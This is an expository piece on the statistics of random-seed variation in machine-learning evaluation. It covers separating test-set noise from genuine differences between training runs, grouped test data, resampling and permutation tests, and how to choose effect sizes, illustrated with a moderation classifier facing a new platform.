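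Jordan trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Picking a lucky seed could therefore raise the test score above 95 percent and appear to remove more than a tenth of the errors.

To see how much of this variation was noise, he measured how often runs got each image wrong and treated the outcomes as independent coin flips with those probabilities. Such coin flips would produce a spread of 0.145 points, and the observed spread was 0.149. The formula gives a genuine spread of 0.033 points, so about 95 percent of the observed variance was noise.

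The errors also looked independent across pairs of images. Among the 60,000 networks, 36.2 percent classified one image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83 percent did. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

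A split-half test led to the same conclusion without the formula. Jordan divided the test images into two halves of 5,000 and compared each network's scores on them. After 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other. If the scores are roughly normal, those runs must have led by about 0.25 points on the half used to select them. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

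No image belongs to both halves, so the covariance between the two scores estimates the genuine variance. But the test needs many runs. On the company's 2,000 new posts, the expected correlation between halves is only about 0.34, and with ten runs a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

After only four epochs of training, however, Jordan observed a spread of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 that independent errors would produce, and estimated that the real differences between models had a spread of 0.52. Among these short runs, those that did well on one half of the test images also tended to do well on the other.

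Small changes in the observed spread can also hide large changes in the genuine spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.5 (its best value) to 1.0, the observed spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the genuine variance increased about fivefold.

### BERT-base and BERT-large

Test-set noise can't be judged from the observed spread in scores alone. For example, Jordan fine-tuned the two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and scored the resulting models on 1,725 test pairs.

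| Training | Observed spread | Noise | Genuine spread | Genuine share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 | 86% |

*Spreads and noise are standard deviations in points. The BERT noise figures and all the shares are calculated from Jordan's results.*

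The noise is almost the same for both models, because they are tested on the same pairs and have similar per-example variation. Almost all of an observed spread of 0.80 points is noise. The extra spread of BERT-large is nearly all due to real differences.

This difference affects whether it helps to fine-tune a model many times and keep the version with the best validation score, as is common. With BERT-base, the top 15 percent of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. With BERT-large, the runs that scored higher really were better models, so choosing among them could help.

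Noise also accounts for little of the variation in some other measures, such as the picture-quality score in *The FID Lottery*. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds in a measure of whether software can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on different sets of test data was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another, compared with 0.03 for ordinary accuracy in Jordan's split-half test.

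### The genuine spreads in the example

The company records each classifier's answers and finds a mean per-example variance of 0.03 on familiar posts and 0.08 on posts from the new platform. The noise variance in squared percentage points is $10{,}000\,\hat v/n$.

| | Familiar posts | Posts from the new platform |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Observed variance | 0.04 | 0.81 |
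| Noise variance | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Genuine variance | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Genuine seed spread | 0.10 points | 0.64 points |

The smaller test set explains part of the wider spread on the new platform. Noise alone would give a spread of about 0.63 points there, compared with 0.17 on familiar posts. But the estimated spread from real differences between models is also 6.4 times as wide on the new platform, while the observed spread is only 4.5 times as wide.

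With ten seeds, these estimates are very uncertain. Subtracting the noise variance from both ends of the chi-squared interval for the observed variance gives an approximate 95 percent interval for the genuine variance. On the new platform, the interval for the observed variance runs from 0.38 to 2.70. Subtracting 0.40 gives just below zero to 2.30, so the genuine spread, which is the square root of the variance, is between 0 and 1.5 points. On familiar posts, the genuine spread is between 0 and 0.32 points.

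The new-platform interval only just reaches zero. If the classifiers were equally accurate on the platform as a whole, ten runs would show a spread of 0.90 points or more only about 3 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the classifiers differ in accuracy, but the company still knows little about the size of the difference.

| Design | Observed spread | Approximate 95% interval for the genuine spread |
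|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, 2,000 posts | 0.90 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 50 seeds, 2,000 posts | 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| 10 seeds, 20,000 posts | 0.67 | 0.42 to 1.2 |

The last row assumes that the genuine spread is 0.64 points, so the observed spread falls to 0.67 as the noise shrinks. Labelling ten times as many posts raises the lower limit about as much as training 40 more classifiers does. It helps less with the upper limit, because the company would still have only ten runs. If the company mainly wants to know whether there is any genuine difference, labelling may be cheaper.

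These intervals all treat the noise variance as known, although the company estimates it from the same runs and posts. This adds little error when the posts are independent. Across 2,000 posts, the mean per-example variance of 0.08 has a standard error of at most about 0.003, so the noise variance could be off by about 0.03 squared points at the 95 percent level. The approximation is much worse when posts come in related groups.

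### A shortcut for calibrated classifiers

For classifiers with two labels, Jordan gives a formula that predicts the noise from the error rate alone:

$$\text{noise variance} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

It relies on calibration, the property behind Jordan's claim that variation between runs is inevitable. Calibration means that when a share $q$ of runs flags each post in a group as harmful, a share $q$ of those posts is harmful. A run then misses a harmful post with probability $q(1-q)$ and flags a harmless one with the same probability, so the error rate is $2q(1-q)$. The per-example variance is $q(1-q)$, half the error rate.

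Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-label tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in observed variance between tasks. With $k$ labels, calibration implies only that the expected observed variance is at least the error rate divided by $nk$. For the full ten-class task, this lower bound corresponds to a spread of about 0.075 points, half of what Jordan observed.

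Jordan (2024) notes in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, the conference version of the paper, that calibration does not constrain the genuine variance. The shortcut estimates the noise, so repeated runs are still needed to determine whether seeds differ on shifted data.

On familiar posts, the shortcut uses the company's 6 percent error rate to estimate a per-example variance of 0.03, which matches the measured value. On the new platform, where the error rate is 18 percent, it estimates 0.09, but the measured value is 0.08. It therefore overstates the noise there and underestimates the genuine spread, giving 0.60 points instead of 0.64.

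The difference is small here but may be larger elsewhere. If the new platform has its own slang and every classifier makes the same mistakes on it, the error rate rises while the per-example variance stays low. The shortcut then subtracts too much and can hide a real difference between seeds. It can also subtract too little if the classifiers disagree about posts that most of them get right.

A safer way to calculate the mean per-example variance is to halve the average disagreement between pairs of runs. This works because two runs of a two-label classifier disagree about a post only when one is right and the other is wrong. The runs don't need to be calibrated, and the company doesn't need to label the posts. In the example, pairs of classifiers disagree on 6 percent of familiar posts and 16 percent of new ones.

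Using the shortcut means assuming that runs disagree as often as they make mistakes. Calibration also implies this when there are more than two labels, but results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the assumption can fail badly under shift. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and also tested them on ObjectNet, whose photographs were collected differently. On ImageNet, the models averaged a 24.1 percent error rate, and pairs of them disagreed on 16.0 percent of images. On ObjectNet, the error rate was 74.1 percent and the disagreement rate was 50.9 percent. The gap between error and disagreement grew from 8 to 23 points.

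### When test examples come in groups

Jordan's derivation assumes that the test examples are independent draws. Many test sets violate this assumption because they contain several sentences built from one template, scans from the same hospital, or photographs from the same camera. Similarly, a classifier that mislabels one post in a thread may well mislabel the replies too. The formula treats all covariance between different posts as a real difference in quality, so it would include some of this test-set noise in its estimate.

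Even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Suppose the company's 2,000 posts come from 200 threads of ten posts each, and that errors within a thread have a correlation of 0.1 across seeds. The noise variance is then 1.9 times as large, 0.76 squared points instead of 0.40, and the estimated genuine spread falls from 0.64 points to about 0.22.

The remedy is to use only covariances between posts from different threads. With $G$ threads of equal size, this is the same estimator with threads in place of posts:

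$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar e_{kg})\right)$$

where $\bar e_{kg}$ is run $k$'s error rate on thread $g$.

Miller shows that the standard error of a single model's score can be much larger when it accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times the standard error that ignores groups. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. These ratios do not apply directly to seed spreads, because they include the effect of difficulty that all the models share. For seeds, it matters whether the differences between models cluster, and Miller gives a separate formula for the difference between two models.

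Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment, and that correlation within groups is not enough to settle it. If a company builds its test set by drawing whole discussion threads at random, it should treat each thread as a group. If it draws individual posts at random from the entire platform, the posts are independent draws even when some discuss the same topic. Cameras or hospitals also count as groups if the result is meant to apply to cameras or hospitals outside the test set.

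### Resampling whole groups

When no simple formula is available, the bootstrap can estimate uncertainty by resampling the data many times. For grouped test examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw as many groups as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the examples in each.
2. Draw the same number of runs as in the experiment, also with replacement.
3. Calculate the result again from the chosen groups and runs.
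4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

*The MultiBERTs* applies this kind of double resampling to the pronoun test for occupational stereotypes that D'Amour and colleagues also used. The test has 720 sentences built from templates about 60 occupations. Because the bias score is a correlation across occupations, the paper resamples the 60 occupations instead of the 720 sentences.

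One study compared further training of existing models with training new models from scratch, both on text with male and female pronouns swapped. Training from scratch lowered the average bias score by 0.064. Resampling both seeds and occupations gave a $p$-value of 0.132, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which would have looked like a clear effect because it ignores the limited number of occupations.

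When the bootstrap is used on a seed spread, drawing with replacement puts several copies of the same thread into the sample, and a run that misses a post in one copy misses it in all of them. If the calculation treats the copies as separate threads, the results will centre on the uncorrected spread of 0.90 points instead of the genuine one. Treating all copies of a thread as one group avoids this. Repeated copies of a run have the opposite effect. With ten runs, they shrink the variance by a tenth, so the company should multiply the resampled variance by 10/9.

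Resampling also works poorly with few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using standard confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and makes the same criticism of the usual adjustment for groups. If the test set contains posts from only three platforms, we can learn little about how seeds would differ on a fourth, whatever method we use.

### Tests for a new camera and for different skin types

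D'Amour and colleagues used other methods to check whether a wider spread was only noise. In one experiment, they fine-tuned ten models with different seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. Jordan's formula does not apply directly to AUC, because AUC is based on comparisons between images rather than a simple average over them.

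The models' AUC varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. To compare the two standard deviations, D'Amour and colleagues used the jackknife, which leaves out one image at a time and derives a standard error from how much the result changes. The difference was 2.47 standard errors (one-sided $p = 0.007$).

This is weaker evidence than the $p$-value suggests. The test, as described, compares the observed standard deviations without removing the noise from each. If the ten models were equally good and their errors equally variable on both sets, noise alone would make the spread on 287 images about 3.6 times as wide as on 3,712. A rough calculation, using accuracy instead of AUC, suggests that this could produce a $z$ of about 2 without any real difference.

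Another result does support a real difference. D'Amour and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities of two of the models with the actual frequency of disease. The results were almost the same for both models on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. But the images come from only one new type of camera, so they do not show how much seeds would differ on others.

In a second experiment, ten models classified skin conditions from photographs, and accuracy seemed to vary more between models on some skin types than overall. The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the smaller number of images in each group could explain this. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and recorded how much accuracy varied between models in each random group. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much variation as the real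 group.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV varied more than a random group of the same size usually would. With four groups tested, one $p$-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. The test also cannot distinguish real differences between seeds from the effect of harder images. If the models are less certain about one skin type, each image adds more noise, and the spread can exceed that of a random group even when all the models are equally good.

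A permutation test that shuffles errors among the models avoids this problem, because each image keeps the same number of errors. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread of their image classifiers with the spread expected if errors fell randomly among the models. For the 50 classifiers, the $p$-value was 0.203 on ImageNet and 0.002 on ObjectNet. For a set of 30 larger models, it was 0.474 on ImageNet and rounded to 0.000 on ObjectNet. The company could run the same test by shuffling each post's errors among the ten classifiers, separately from the other posts. If its posts come in threads, it should apply the same shuffle to every post in a thread, so that errors that occur together stay together.

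## Choosing an effect size

A $p$-value measures how surprising the data would be if the models did not differ. It doesn't measure how large the difference is, because it also depends on the amount of data. An effect size expresses the size of a difference as a number. There are several effect sizes to choose from, and the same result can look trivial in one and very large in another.

### Statistical and practical significance

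A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and practically significant if it is big enough to change what someone should do.

Suppose two of the company's classifiers disagree on 16 percent of posts from the new platform. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about $\sqrt{0.16/n}$. On 2,000 posts, that is 0.89 points, so the difference has to reach about 1.8 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. On a million posts, 0.08 points is enough. These thresholds depend on the disagreement rate and the number of posts, and don't account for the consequences of a wrong decision.

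A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, Cohen (1990) recalls a newspaper story about a study of nearly 14,000 children that found a small but significant link between height and test scores. In a sample that large, a correlation of 0.0278 is significant at the 0.001 level. Cohen calculated that if a correlation that weak reflected cause and effect, raising a child's IQ by 30 points would take about 14 feet of extra height. The journal article actually reported a correlation of about 0.11, which reduces the figure to 3.5 feet.

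The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as no difference. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image-recognition system on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The average accuracies of two versions differed by 0.100 points over three seeds, with a 95 percent interval from −0.622 to 0.822. These data are compatible with a gain of 0.8 points or a loss of 0.6, and the paper says they do not establish equivalent performance.

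### Four ways to compare two accuracies

Let two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and error rates $e_1 = 1 - a_1$ and $e_2 = 1 - a_2$. The table shows four measures of effect size for an increase in accuracy from 94 to 95 percent and for one from 50 to 51 percent.

| Measure | Formula | 94% to 95% | 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | $a_2 - a_1$ | 1 point | 1 point |
| Relative reduction in error | $(e_1 - e_2)/e_1$ | 16.7% | 2.0% |
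| Log-odds difference | $\ln(a_2/e_2) - \ln(a_1/e_1)$ | 0.193 | 0.040 |
| Cohen's $h$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{a_2} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{a_1}$ | 0.044 | 0.020 |

The two improvements are equal in raw points. By the other measures, the first is 8.3, 4.8 or 2.2 times as large as the second.

The raw difference is the number of extra correct decisions, which is one per hundred posts in both cases. Cohen considered raw differences between averages excellent measures of effect size when readers understand the units. However, they do not show how many mistakes there were to begin with.

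The relative reduction in error distinguishes the two improvements. If moderators have to correct every mistake and the platform receives 100,000 posts a day, the first improvement cuts their work from 6,000 posts to 5,000, or about 17 percent, and the second cuts it from 50,000 to 49,000, or 2 percent. But the percentage depends on the direction of the comparison, since going from 5 percent error to 6 is a rise of 20 percent. It can also make a small improvement sound impressive when mistakes are rare. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent halves the errors but corrects only one post in a thousand. The relative change in accuracy gives the opposite ranking, with 1.1 percent for the first improvement and 2 percent for the second.

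The log-odds difference avoids these inconsistencies. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, which is 15.7 at 94 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. The log-odds difference is the logarithm of the ratio between them, here 0.193. Its size is the same whichever accuracy comes first and whether one counts right or wrong answers. However, few people can convert a log-odds difference of 0.193 into a number of posts, and the measure grows without limit near 0 and 100 percent. Going from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, for example, gives 0.69.

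Cohen's $h$ measures how easy a difference between two proportions is to detect. A proportion estimated from a sample varies less near 0 or 1 than near one half, and the arcsine formula stretches the ends of the scale to compensate. The gap between 45 and 65 percent and the gap between 5 and 25 percent are both 20 points, but $h$ is 0.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second. With 46 examples in each group, a test at the 5 percent level would detect the first gap about half the time and the second about 82 percent of the time.

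That reasoning assumes two separate samples, whereas the company tests all its classifiers on the same posts. How easily it can detect a difference then depends on how often the classifiers disagree. If one scores 94 percent and the other 95 percent on 10,000 posts, $h$ is 0.044 however often they disagree, but the gap is 4.1 standard errors when they disagree on 6 percent of the posts and 7.1 when they disagree on 2 percent.

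Raw points are the best choice for the company because they convert directly into a number of posts, and its choice of classifier will depend on how many posts each one gets wrong. If the main concern is the workload of correcting mistakes, the relative reduction in error should be reported alongside them.

### Cohen's d and its labels

When the comparison is between two recipes, researchers often divide the difference between their average scores by the spread between runs:

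$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_B - \bar{a}_A}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{2}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the seed spreads of the two recipes, and the formula for $s$ assumes both have the same number of runs. If recipe B is better by one point, $d$ is 6.7 when the seed spread is 0.15 points and 0.5 when the seed spread is 2 points.

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explains that he intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer would probably notice with the naked eye, a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it. He says he set the values subjectively. Elsewhere he recommended them only when a researcher has no better basis for judging an effect, and warned that the words mean different things in different fields.

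In the psychological research Cohen had in mind, the denominator is usually the spread between people. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a medium difference is 7.5 IQ points. An observer might notice a difference of that size because differences between people are familiar from ordinary life. Users of a classifier, however, don't see the spread between its training seeds. If that spread is 0.15 points, an improvement of 0.12 points counts as large, although it corrects only 12 posts in 10,000. If the spread is 2 points, an improvement of 1 point is only medium, although it corrects 100 posts in 10,000.

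Cohen's labels for $h$ fit no better. He lists 90 and 95 percent as an example of a small difference, with $h$ about 0.20, but a classifier that went from 90 to 95 percent accuracy would make half as many mistakes.

The value of $d$ also depends on which standard deviation is used, so the same difference could count as small or large. The two versions in *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* had seed standard deviations of 0.379 and 0.120 points. The difference of 0.100 points between the versions gives a $d$ of 0.26 with the first standard deviation, 0.83 with the second and 0.36 with the formula above.

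The size of the test set also affects $d$, because the observed seed spread includes test-set noise. On the new platform, a one-point improvement has a $d$ of 1.1 with the observed spread of 0.90 points and 1.6 with the genuine spread of 0.64. The company could raise $d$ by labelling more test posts, without improving either recipe.

The effect size $d$ is a good measure of how reliably one recipe beats another. If both recipes' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the chance that a random run of the better recipe outscores a random run of the other is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A more reliable advantage takes fewer runs to detect.

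| $d$ | Chance that the better recipe wins with one run each | Runs of each recipe needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 393 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 26 |
| 6.7 | nearly 100% | 2 |

*The last column gives the runs needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, without pairing.*

Even with a "large" $d$, the worse recipe will do better 29 percent of the time if a researcher trains each recipe once. This makes $d$ useful for planning experiments and for judging claims based on single runs. If the company will train only one classifier with the new recipe, $d$ also indicates how likely it is to benefit from the change, but it still needs the raw difference to know how large that benefit would be.

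### Ratios and shares of variance

The measures so far compare two scores or two averages. To describe how much the seed matters, some researchers compare variances instead. One option is to divide the genuine variance on the shifted test set by the genuine variance on the in-distribution one:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed, shifted}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{seed, in-distribution}}}$$

For the company, $R$ is $0.41/0.01 = 41$. Because variances are squared, this sounds more dramatic than saying the spread is 6.4 times as wide, which is equivalent. The ratio has no units, so it would be the same if the spread rose from 0.01 points to 0.064, a difference too small to matter.

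The ratio is also very imprecise when the denominator is small. The ratio of the observed variances, 0.81 and 0.04, is about 20, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 82 if the scores on the two platforms vary independently. The ratio of the genuine variances has no useful upper limit, because the true variance on familiar posts could be close to zero. A ratio can support the claim that seeds matter more under shift, but a report should also give the spreads in points.

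The share of variance due to the seed is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

and its weakness is that the total depends on what else varies. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment, the seed accounted for only 1.3 percent of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeded, since most of the variation came from the map and from chance in the agent's moves. For an agent's success rate over all 64 maps, with one attempt at each, the share was about 58 percent. The genuine seed spread was 5.7 points in both calculations.

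The company's figures have the same problem. The seed accounts for about half of the observed variance on the new platform. With 20,000 test posts instead of 2,000, its share would rise to about 91 percent because the noise would shrink, even though the classifiers would differ no more than before. A share of variance is useful for deciding whether more seeds or more test posts would make a result more precise, but not for deciding whether the company should worry about the seed.

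### Standard deviation, typical gap and range

Someone choosing a classifier may find a standard deviation hard to interpret. The typical gap, which is the expected absolute difference in accuracy between two randomly chosen seeds, answers a more concrete question. If accuracies are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

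$$\text{typical gap} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

With the genuine seed spreads from the example, the typical gap between two seeds is 0.11 points on familiar posts and 0.72 on the new platform. About one in twenty pairs of seeds would differ by more than 1.8 points there. These figures are as uncertain as the spreads they come from, and the interval for the new platform's typical gap runs from 0 to about 1.7 points.

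Many papers report the range, which is the difference between the best and worst runs. The range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow as researchers add runs, because each new run can set a new high or low.

| Seeds | Expected range in standard deviations | Expected range if the observed spread is 0.90 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.8 points |
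| 50 | 4.5 | 4.0 points |

A study that reports a range of 2.8 points from 10 seeds and another that reports 4.0 points from 50 may have measured the same variability, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs. Over Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs, the range was more than nine times the observed standard deviation. Dividing a published range by the figure in the middle column gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation if the scores are close to normally distributed. The estimate is much less reliable if one run has collapsed, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

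The range is appropriate when the set of models is fixed. If the company will deploy one of its ten existing classifiers, the gap between the best and the worst is the most accuracy it could lose by picking one at random. The company should again allow for noise, which widens the gap in observed scores. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.64 points, the expected gap between the best and worst of ten is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 in the observed scores.

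### When to show every run

A single summary can hide the most important feature of the results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. They made four versions of the task, using random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. They trained each model on one version and tested it on all four, so every model had one in-distribution test set and three shifted ones.

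The two models that generalised best were both pretrained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match pictures with captions. The first was a vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6 percent on new squiggles and 96.7 to 99.1 percent on the other versions. The second was a ResNet, an older type of network, fine-tuned on handwritten characters. Its medians were 97.4 percent on new characters and 82.1 to 92.8 percent on the other versions.

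Tartaglini and colleagues also plotted every seed, and the scores formed two separate clusters. One of the five vision transformers and two of the five ResNets did much worse than the others on all three shifted test sets. The median of five runs is the third-best score, so it stayed in the upper cluster in both cases. Each model's runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that this order can determine whether the model finds a solution that generalises.

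The mean and standard deviation would have shown that something was wrong, but not what. Suppose four runs score 98 percent and one scores 70. The mean is 92.4 percent, which no run is near, and the standard deviation is 12.5 points. A reader who assumes a normal distribution would expect some runs in the 80s. Cohen similarly complained that readers of psychology papers cannot tell from means and standard deviations that, for instance, nobody scored between 72 and 90.

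When results across seeds fall into two clusters, the useful effect sizes are the share of seeds in the lower cluster and the distance between the clusters. Five seeds are too few to estimate that share precisely. If one of the five lands in the lower cluster, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent, and if two do, from about 5 to 85 percent.

With ten or twenty runs, it makes sense to plot every score. If there are several test sets, joining each seed's scores with a line shows whether the same seeds do badly on all of them, as in the same-different experiment, or different seeds do badly on each. For hundreds of runs, a histogram is enough.

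### What accuracy hides

The company's classifiers, like Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, disagree far more often than their accuracies suggest. For any two of them, let $b$ be the share of posts that only the first gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. With two labels, they disagree on a share $b + c$ of posts, but their accuracies differ by only $b - c$. The company's figures imply the following results for an average pair of seeds.

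| Out of 100 posts | Familiar posts | Posts from the new platform |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 91 | 74 |
| Only one right | 6 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |

If the new platform receives 100,000 posts a day, two seeds will make different decisions on about 16,000 of them. With a typical gap of 0.72 points, the better seed is right on about 8,360 of these and the worse one on about 7,640. Switching to the better seed therefore adds about 720 correct decisions a day, but it changes about 16,000 decisions, more than twenty times as many.

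Disagreement can be measured without labels. The rate in a random sample is also an unbiased estimate of the rate on the whole platform, so there is no noise to subtract. However, it does not show which classifier is better or whether the disputed posts matter. A rate of 16 percent is less worrying if most of those posts are borderline cases that human moderators would also disagree about than if they include obvious threats.

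How much disagreement matters depends on how the company uses the output. If it only wants to estimate what share of posts is harmful, mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, and it hardly matters which posts each classifier gets wrong. But if the classifier removes posts, someone whose post disappears because of the seed has a reasonable complaint, even if another seed would have removed just as many posts by mistake. Retraining with a new seed could also reverse decisions on 16 percent of the new platform's posts although the rules haven't changed, and users who post the same kind of thing every week would notice.

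Accuracy also counts missing a harmful post and wrongly flagging a harmless one as equal mistakes. Suppose two seeds each get 360 of the 2,000 test posts wrong. The first misses 240 harmful posts and wrongly flags 120 harmless ones, while the second misses 120 and wrongly flags 240. Their accuracy is identical, but the first leaves twice as many harmful posts online. In such a case, the company should calculate the seed spread separately for each kind of mistake.

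Averages can hide differences between groups of users in the same way. Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by its share of the posts. If 5 percent of the posts are in a particular dialect, a 20-point fall in accuracy on those posts lowers overall accuracy by only one point, and a gain of just over one point on all the other posts would cancel it. Two seeds could then both score 82 percent overall while one gets 80 percent of the dialect posts right and the other gets 60 percent. When the company must treat groups fairly, or when mistakes harm one group more than others, the seed spread for the worst-served group is more informative than the overall spread.

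Small groups make that spread hard to measure. A test set of 2,000 posts would contain only about 100 in the dialect. If the per-example variance there is 0.08, as on the platform as a whole, noise alone would produce a spread of 2.8 points between seeds. To reduce that noise to 0.63 points, as on the full test set, the company would have to label about 2,000 posts in the dialect. The company should also choose the groups before testing. If it checks many small groups and reports each seed's lowest score, that score will usually come from a group with an unlucky sample, and every seed will look worse than it is.

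## Choosing what to compare the difference with

On the new platform, the typical gap between two of the company's classifiers is 0.72 points. That is about six times the gap on familiar posts, but only 6 percent of the accuracy they lost in moving there. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how much the gap grew, and the second measures how large it is relative to the overall loss in accuracy.

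| Compared with | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No genuine difference | Do seeds differ at all on the new platform? | Probably, since noise alone would give so wide a spread about 3% of the time |
| Typical gap on familiar posts | Does the seed matter more after the shift? | About 6 times 0.11 points |
| Accuracy lost to the shift | How much of the loss could another seed recover? | 6% of 12 points |
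| Gain from another recipe | Could a lucky seed pass for a better recipe? | Depends on the gain and the number of runs |
| Gap predicted from familiar posts | Do seeds differ more than their familiar accuracy implies? | About 3 times 0.25 points |
| Gain from combining classifiers | What could the company gain without choosing a seed? | About 40% of 1.9 points |

### Zero, familiar posts and the loss from the shift

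Zero is the easiest baseline to exceed. Two seeds produce different models, which are unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy, so a large enough experiment will nearly always find some genuine spread. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs, this spread was 0.033 points, or about three images in 10,000. It still makes sense to test against zero first, because the other comparisons mean little if the difference may not exist.

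Comparing the gap under the shift with the gap on familiar posts shows whether the shift has magnified the effect of the seed. But if the classifiers also differed by 0.72 points on familiar posts, the ratio of the two gaps would fall from 6 to 1, even though the company would have more reason to worry about the seed.

Comparing the gap with the 12-point loss helps the company decide what to work on first. A typical change of seed would recover little of the loss, so collecting training posts from the new platform is probably a better use of its time. The same gap would be 36 percent of a 2-point loss, although it would still affect about 720 decisions in every 100,000. Some of the 12 points may be impossible to recover because the new posts are harder to judge. If a classifier trained on plenty of posts from the new platform reached only 85 percent there, about 3 points would be recoverable,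 and the 0.72-point gap would be nearly a quarter of that.

Whether the gap matters also depends on how serious a wrong decision would be and how easily the company could avoid making one, and neither ratio measures either.

### Gains claimed for competing methods

Researchers often judge seed differences against the improvements that papers report for new methods. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 90.14 to 91.41 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. When he shortened the training and used 10,000 seeds, it ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. He also fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and each model's best and worst runs were about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. Picard says that computer-vision researchers widely treat gaps of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10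 and 0.5 on ImageNet as significant, and that selective conferences accept them as grounds for publication.

These ranges are wide mainly because he trained so many models. If scores were normally distributed, the expected range would be about 6.1 standard deviations over 500 runs and 7.7 over 10,000, close to what he found. Two of the 500 longer runs typically differ by only about 0.23 points, and about one pair in 13 would differ by half a point or more.

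Extreme scores matter when researchers search for them, even unintentionally. Picard points out that researchers adjust a model many times before submitting a paper, and that major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. An adjustment that does nothing useful still acts like a new seed. With a standard deviation of 0.20 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 0.3 points above average.

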